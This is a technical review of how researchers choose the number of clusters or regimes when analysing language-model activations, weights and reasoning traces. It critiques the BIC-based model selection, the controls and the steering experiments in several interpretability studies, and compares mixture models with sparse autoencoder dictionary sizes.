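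The study's main evidence comes from a test that the HMM did not use. Guan applied every classifier to every other window and measured macro F1, an accuracy score that weights each category equally, after adjusting for how hard each window was. Classifiers scored higher on windows in their own state than on other windows, by 0.109 on Fakeddit and 0.018 on Yelp.

Most of this advantage doesn't depend on where the HMM put its boundaries. When Guan cut the Fakeddit timeline into 11 blocks of nearly equal length, the advantage was 0.104, or 95% of what it was with the HMM's boundaries. For Yelp, 15 equal blocks gave 0.0167, compared with 0.0184 for the HMM. Guan interprets this to mean that a few large shifts dominate each timeline and any division into contiguous blocks will capture them, while the HMM locates them more precisely.

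The small difference does count somewhat in the HMM's favour. Its Fakeddit states contain 57 pairs of windows, compared with 39 in the equal blocks, so its advantage was slightly larger even though it grouped more windows together. The reported p-value below 0.0001 adds little, however, because the test shuffled the state labels freely among windows. This mixes early and late periods, and almost any contiguous division would beat such groupings. A more useful test would compare the HMM's states with many divisions made by placing ten boundaries at random.

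Windows in the same state are closer in time, so another of Guan's controls compared only pairs the same distance apart in time. The advantage of sharing a state fell to 0.027 on Fakeddit and 0.006 on Yelp. A further control used a regression to adjust for differences in the mix of categories as well as distance in time. On Fakeddit, this mix was a better predictor of how well classifiers transferred between states than distance in weight space was, with rank correlations of −0.88 and −0.62 respectively. After the adjustment, the regression still found an advantage of 0.037 on Fakeddit. It gave −0.0003 on Yelp, although a second version of the control found a small advantage of 0.005 there.

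Given these controls, the Fakeddit weights probably carry information about changes in the data other than changes in the mix of categories. The evidence from Yelp is much weaker. The p-values are probably too small in both cases, because the tests shuffled pairs of windows as though the pairs were independent. Each Fakeddit window appears in 68 of the 1,190 ordered pairs, so one unusual window affects many of them.

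None of the controls varies K, so they are evidence that shifts exist, but not that there are 11. Repeating the transfer test with three, five and eight states would show how many boundaries matter. To validate K, Guan could hide every third window for all ten seeds, treat those windows as missing when fitting the HMM, and score how well the HMM predicts them at each K.

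## Clusters in activations and reasoning traces

A transcript can be described with ten checklist marks, but a single activation has thousands of entries. The number of parameters in an unrestricted Gaussian component grows with the square of the number of entries. Researchers therefore compress activations before clustering them, and the compression often affects the number of clusters, K, more than the choice of selection criterion does.

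### What a component costs in high dimensions

Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so each unrestricted component adds about 8.4 million parameters. With one million activations, BIC accepts another component only if it improves the log-likelihood by at least these amounts:

| Dimensions | Parameters per component | Total gain needed (nats) | Gain needed per activation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
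| 3 | 10 | 69 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 66 | 456 | 0.0005 |
| 40 | 861 | 5,948 | 0.006 |
| 4,096 | 8,394,753 | 58 million | 58 |

The gain of 58 nats per activation that BIC requires is almost impossible to achieve. Suppose the activations form two groups of equal size that differ only in their centres, which are 100 standard deviations apart. One Gaussian can cover both groups by stretching along the line between them, and replacing it with two gains only 3.2 nats per activation. BIC would therefore select one cluster, even though the groups are clearly separate. AIC requires 8.4 nats, so it would also select one. If the components share a covariance matrix, BIC requires only 0.03 nats per activation for an extra component, so it would easily select two.

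Reducing the activations to three dimensions removes the obstacle, but the result depends on which three dimensions the analyst keeps. Principal components preserve the directions of greatest variance, which need not be the ones that separate groups. In Smyth's weather data, the number of clusters fell from three to one as more principal components were added. Similarly, Harrasse and colleagues found that their type of model of reasoning traces often used more states and switched between them more frequently with principal components than with an encoder trained to place neighbouring sentences close together.

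### Components that are not kinds

Adding a component to a Gaussian mixture can improve the fit wherever a single Gaussian fits the data badly, which can happen for many reasons other than the data containing separate kinds.

Unequal spread is one of them. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all points in a round cloud of activations lie close to a typical distance from the centre. If half the activations have a spread 10% larger than the rest around the same centre, distance alone separates the halves almost perfectly. Adding a second spherical component then improves the fit by 8.6 nats per activation, about 300 times what BIC requires. In three dimensions, the same difference in spread yields a gain of only 0.00008 nats per activation, and even a million activations barely justify a second unrestricted component.

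If the spread varies continuously, the overall distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The mixture then splits the cloud into concentric shells, and the number of shells grows with the amount of data, as the misspecification theorem implies. Real activations show this kind of misfit. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) predicted the activation at the end of each sentence from the activation at the end of the previous sentence. Neither a Gaussian nor a Laplace distribution fit the sizes of the prediction errors. They took this as a sign of hidden regimes, but a single process with an irregular error distribution would also produce it.

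Curves have a similar effect. A feature such as the month of the year might trace a circle in activation space. If the noise around the circle is 1% of its radius, it takes about twelve Gaussians to make the bend within each smaller than the noise. With 5% noise, it takes five or six. The count follows from the noise level and would be the same for a feature with no natural divisions, even though twelve clusters would look like the twelve months.

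This matters for claims that models reason in distinct phases. Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, fitted switching linear systems to activations from 997 mathematical reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The shifts in activations at phase boundaries were statistically significant but small, at 0.29 standard deviations along the second principal component. If boundary and non-boundary steps were equally common, someone using that component alone to tell them apart would be right about 56% of the time.

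### Regimes in base and reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues reached a more favourable view of discrete states in July 2026. They studied how fine-tuning a model for reasoning changes how its activations move from sentence to sentence. They compared three base models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, including the Llama model that Gupta and Kumar studied. They also compared Qwen2.5-32B with its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B. The problems came from three mathematical benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test.

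The analysis has four steps:

1. Sample a complete answer to each problem, split it into sentences, and record the activation at the last token of each sentence.
2. Train an encoder that maps these activations to a few dimensions. It pulls neighbouring sentences together and pushes apart sentences that are distant in the trace or come from different problems.
3. Fit a switching linear system, with one linear rule per regime, for each K.
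4. Choose the K with the lowest BIC.

The results, averaged over the four benchmarks, were:

| Model pair | States (base) | States (reasoning) | Probability of staying (base) | Probability of staying (reasoning) | Transition structure (base) | Transition structure (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Llama-8B | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
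| Qwen-14B | 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5/QwQ-32B | 5.25 | 5.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The researchers describe the number of states as an effective number, the exponential of the entropy of the share of time spent in each state. Five equally used states give 5, while five states used 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time give 3.4. But the published values look more like averages of whole numbers, so the table probably shows the average K that BIC selected. For example, the base Qwen-1.5B model has a value of exactly 2.00 on MATH-500, with no variation between repeated runs. Under the entropy formula, two states would have to share the time almost equally in every run.

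Reasoning models had more states in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with one tie. The difference was large for the two smaller Qwen models and slight for the 32B pair. For Llama-8B, the reasoning version had fewer states on three of the four benchmarks, but an increase from 3.0 to 5.2 on MATH-500 brought the averages level. These figures don't support the paper's statement that K is consistently larger for reasoning models.

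The researchers regard the rise in transition structure as their most consistent result. This score is the average distance between each row of the transition table and a row in which every state is equally likely. If a state persists with probability p and otherwise moves to each of the others equally often, the score is

p − 1/K

This formula reproduces all eight averages in the table to within 0.02, so the score gives almost no information beyond the number of states and the probability of staying. For Qwen-1.5B, the probability of staying hardly changed, so nearly all of the rise from 0.39 to 0.61 comes from BIC choosing a larger K.

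### Trace length

Reasoning models usually write much longer traces than base models. Longer traces provide more observations, which by itself can raise the K that BIC selects. The appendices describe controls for correctness, sentence order, the encoder and the prior, but they don't describe matching trace length, either between models or in total.

The effect could be large. Suppose a fifth regime improves the fit by 0.005 nats per sentence in both versions of a model, and the embedding has three dimensions. With a thousand traces of 10 sentences, the gain is 50 nats, which is below the BIC threshold of 120, so the fifth regime is left out. With a thousand traces of 100 sentences, the gain is 500 nats and the threshold is only 150, so the regime is included. Sentences within a trace also depend on one another, so their number overstates the effective sample size, probably by more in long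 traces.

The results across benchmarks are weak evidence that sample size affects K. MATH-500 has the fewest problems, 500 compared with 7,473 in GSM8K, and its K was the lowest or joint lowest for five of the eight models. But SVAMP has only 800 problems, and its K was the lowest or joint lowest for only three models. MATH-500 also has longer solutions, so the number of problems is only a rough guide to the number of sentences.

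Trace length can affect persistence even when K is fixed. If a 10-sentence trace passes through four stages, three of its nine steps change stage, so the probability of staying in the same stage is 67%. For a 40-sentence trace with the same four stages, it is 92%. Longer traces may therefore explain part of the greater persistence in reasoning models. The researchers could separate the effect of length from that of model type by repeating the analysis on traces with the same number of sentences.

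### What the controls rule out

Harrasse and colleagues checked whether reasoning models looked different only because they gave more correct answers. On GSM8K, they kept the problems that both versions had solved, 1,065 for Qwen-1.5B and 1,116 for Qwen-14B, and set K to five. The average stay in one state rose from 2.2 to 4.7 sentences for Qwen-1.5B and from 2.9 to 8.7 for Qwen-14B. This is better evidence of a difference than the BIC results because both versions had the same K, and the researchers' clone-state theorem shows that surplus states can lower persistence. The comparison does not rule out an effect of answer length, since two correct answers can differ greatly in length.

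The encoder learns to put neighbouring sentences close together, which might create persistence. As another control, the researchers retrained it with random, non-adjacent pairs from the same trace and again set K to five. In all 12 comparisons, the reasoning model still had a higher probability of staying than the base model, so the encoder's training on neighbouring sentences can't explain the difference. For Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, the probabilities were 0.82 and 0.44.

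They also varied a prior on the transition probabilities, and the number of states changed by at most 0.10. They call this a persistence prior, but their formula adds the same amount to every entry of the transition table, so it doesn't favour staying in the same state. With thousands of transitions, the prior would have little influence anyway.

Shuffling the sentences within each trace had a much larger effect:

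| Model on GSM8K | Average stay, real order | Average stay, shuffled | Gain in R², real order | Gain in R², shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.16 | 1.32 | +0.062 | −0.437 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 6.12 | 2.14 | +0.049 | −0.250 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.20 | 1.96 | +0.075 | −0.341 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 7.98 | 3.04 | +0.061 | −0.349 |
| Llama-8B, base | 6.48 | 4.55 | +0.088 | −0.165 |
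| Llama-8B, reasoning | 7.82 | 3.05 | +0.039 | −0.166 |

Average stays are measured in sentences, and the gain in R² is the switching model's improvement over a single linear rule. Shuffling the sentences turned every gain into a loss, so the states depend on sentence order. But shuffling also destroys smooth drift, so a gradual process with no separate regimes would show the same result.

The gains in prediction from using several regimes are small, and they are larger for the base version in all three pairs. The same is true on MATH-500. We might expect the opposite if reasoning models had a richer set of regimes.

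In the state-swap test, the researchers kept the fitted rules but assigned them to the wrong states. Prediction became much worse for every model and benchmark, especially in later layers. This shows that the rules differ and that each works best in its own state. But if activations followed one smooth curve, the best linear rule at the start would also differ from the best rule at the end, and swapping them would worsen prediction just as much. The test therefore supports the states as useful local approximations, but it doesn't show that there are five of them.

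A more informative control would be to run the whole procedure on traces simulated from a smooth process without regimes, matched to the real traces in length and noise, and check whether five states also gives the best BIC.

The states do have some connection with the text. Another language model labelled each sentence with a reasoning stage, and one state of the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. In Qwen-14B, these two kinds of sentence were mostly in separate states. The researchers suggest that larger models develop more specialised states. However, BIC also chose more states for Qwen-14B on this benchmark (an average of 6.6, compared with 4.8 for Qwen-1.5B), and extra states alone can separate activities that previously shared one.

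### Using the states to change behaviour

In two further experiments, Harrasse and colleagues used the states to influence a model's answers. The first steered base models towards the dynamics of their reasoning versions. Every 20 tokens, a program found the nearest reasoning-model state, looked up the state most likely to follow it, and nudged the base model's activation towards that state. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering and eight new attempts, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of its 50 GSM8K problems and 24% of its 49 MATH-500 problems. Llama-8B solved 46% of its GSM8K problems and 33% of its MATH-500 problems.

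The paper compares these figures with the base model's score of zero, which is zero only because of how the researchers selected the problems. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. Some of the apparent improvement is therefore almost certainly due to chance. The paper doesn't report results for eight new attempts without steering, which would measure that part, or for steering in random directions by the same amount, which would show whether the chosen direction matters.

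The other experiment compares PrefixGuard with a proper baseline, self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers. PrefixGuard starts four answers, stops each at a quarter of the token budget, and continues the most promising one. It then generates some fresh attempts and picks a final answer. It scores answers partly by how long they spend in states associated with failure. PrefixGuard beat self-consistency in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of 21 problems on which the baseline's standard deviation was 21.7 points.

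This is reasonable evidence that the fitted system can help select answers. However, PrefixGuard combines the states with other signals from the encoder, and neither experiment varied K. Repeating PrefixGuard with two, five and ten states would show whether its success depends on the number BIC chose.

### Four regimes and five clusters in earlier work

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a similar switching model in 2025 and chose K = 4. They collected about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from eight language models and reduced them to 40 principal components, which accounted for about half of the variance. They then fitted Gaussian mixtures to the prediction errors of a single linear rule. They report that AIC and BIC suggested four components, but they don't give the scores.

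They chose K using a mixture model that ignores order, then used it in a model of sequences, where each regime adds many more parameters. An unrestricted mixture component in 40 dimensions has 861 parameters, so with 40,000 transitions BIC favours adding one only if the log-likelihood rises by about 4,600 nats. A fourth regime with its own 40-by-40 prediction rule adds about 2,470 parameters and requires a gain of about 13,000 nats, so the K that suits the mixture may not suit the switching model.

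The data preparation could also have produced clusters. The researchers appear to have pooled errors from all eight models, whose activations may differ in scale. They also discarded transitions below a minimum size, which removes the middle of the distribution, so even a single Gaussian cloud would no longer look like one. The 40,000 transitions came from about 9,800 traces, or roughly four per trace, so switching among four lasting regimes would be hard to observe.

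The four-regime model explained 74% of the variance on held-out data, well above the 58% for a one-regime version, but the paper gives no results for two, three or five regimes. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted misleading prompts into reasoning traces and measured how far the model came to endorse false claims, this time using three regimes. The main text bases this choice on the two peaks in the belief scores plus a transitional range, while the appendix attributes it to BIC on validation data. Applying BIC to validation data penalises complexity twice, because held-out likelihood already falls when the model overfits.

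*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sets K to five for every model and benchmark and gives no rule for choosing it. It represents each reasoning step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates information from all the steps so far. Each new step adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so none of the 64 eigenvalues can fall. K-means can therefore group steps largely by how far the trace has progressed.

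The average positions of the clusters fit this explanation. The table shows them for the Llama model, from earliest to latest:

| Benchmark | Earliest | | | | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.16 | 1.58 | 2.14 | 3.09 | 6.47 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 1.18 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 3.06 | 6.46 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.17 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 3.15 | 6.50 |

Yu and colleagues think their method is robust because similar clusters recur across subjects. But it would be surprising if social and mathematical reasoning went through the same five functions at almost exactly the same steps. The researchers' hand-written labels are also hard to reconcile with functional stages, since "answer synthesis" comes third and "scenario description" fourth. With K = 8, the method would probably have cut the traces into eight slices instead of five.

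### K as resolution in a mixture of factor analysers

Shafran and colleagues treat the number of components more as a choice about level of detail. Their February 2026 study uses a mixture of factor analysers, which avoids most of the difficulty of high dimensions without first projecting the data into a smaller space. Each component is a Gaussian region with its own centre and its own ten directions of variation. The model treats variation in all other directions as noise, with the same variances for every component. In 4,096 dimensions, a component then has about 45,000 parameters instead of the 8.4 million needed for a full covariance matrix.

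The researchers set K by hand to 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 and fitted each size to two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B. As K rose, more regions became narrow, covering a specific word or pattern rather than a broad topic. The shift was strong in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions remained broad even with 32,000 components. At larger K, variation within regions also reflected meaning more often and grammar or formatting less often.

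Larger K also reduced the error when the researchers used the mixture to reconstruct new activations:

| Model and layer | Factor analysers, K = 1,000 | K = 8,000 | K = 32,000 | K-means, K = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The last column shows how much K depends on the assumed cluster shape. A thousand regions with ten directions each reconstruct activations slightly better than 32,000 k-means clusters, which have only a centre. The number of clusters reported at a given error could therefore differ by a factor of 32 depending on the method.

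BIC might still have favoured 32,000 components over 8,000, even though the improvement between them is smaller than the one from 1,000 to 8,000. With 100 million activations from Llama, the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 100 nats per activation to justify the extra components. If the fall in error at layer 22 came equally from every dimension, the gain would be roughly 250 nats, and the largest model would have the best BIC. For layer 18 of Gemma, the same rough calculation gives a gain of 51 nats, short of the required 56. These gains are probably overstated because tokens from the same document are not independent, but they show that using BIC could easily lead to tens of thousands of regions.

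Besides measuring reconstruction, the researchers ran a steering test. They pushed a model's activation towards the centre of a region and asked another language model to rate whether the text matched the region's description and remained fluent. Increasing K did not consistently improve the ratings. They suggest that larger mixtures mainly split broad concepts into narrower ones, each of which still steers towards its own description. The test therefore can't be used to choose between resolutions, since a region about comedy films can score as well as one about films in general.

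A benchmark for locating specific information inside the network gave clearer results, though it used separate, much smaller mixtures. In one task, a method must isolate a fact about a city, such as its continent, so that changing the activation changes the answer. In another, it must isolate the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers tried K = 25 and 50 for the city facts and K = 100 and 250 for the multiple-choice task, and reported results for the best combination of settings. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the settings using the same score they reported.

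For the city facts, a single factor analyser did as well as the mixture on both Gemma and Llama, so one region (K = 1) was enough. Multiple choice needed many regions, because a single factor analyser reached only 35.0% on Gemma and 34.8% on Llama, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the mixture. On Gemma, the city facts could also be located using only the centres of the regions, with no loss of accuracy. The same information was therefore available as either a choice of region or a direction within one large region. This is a good reason not to treat the regions as the units in which the network stores it.

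### Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for decomposing activations. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of the few that are active. The size of the dictionary is a setting similar to K. Shafran and colleagues compared their mixtures with published SAEs with about 65,000 features for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama.

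The size of an SAE's dictionary is not comparable with K, because a mixture usually assigns an activation to one region, whereas an SAE combines many features at once. Even a small dictionary can therefore describe a very large number of activations. Both methods tend to split one concept into several pieces. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often breaks up into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. An SAE can also spread one curved concept over many features, and nothing in the dictionary shows that they belong together.

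Description length can help decide whether a larger dictionary is worthwhile. Consider an SAE with 65,536 features, of which 50 are active for each activation. Naming the active features takes about 406 nats per activation. Doubling the dictionary adds 35 nats, because each active feature takes 0.69 nats more to name. The larger dictionary therefore shortens the total description only if it reconstructs activations more accurately or uses fewer features at a time. Naming one feature fewer saves about 8 nats, so using five fewer would offset the increase, not counting the nats needed to send the larger dictionary itself.

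Doubling the number of equally used regions in a mixture adds only 0.69 nats per activation, because each activation is encoded with one region instead of 50 features. Splitting therefore adds much less to the description length in a mixture than in an SAE. Most of the length added by a larger K comes from describing the regions themselves, and this part shrinks per activation as the dataset grows.
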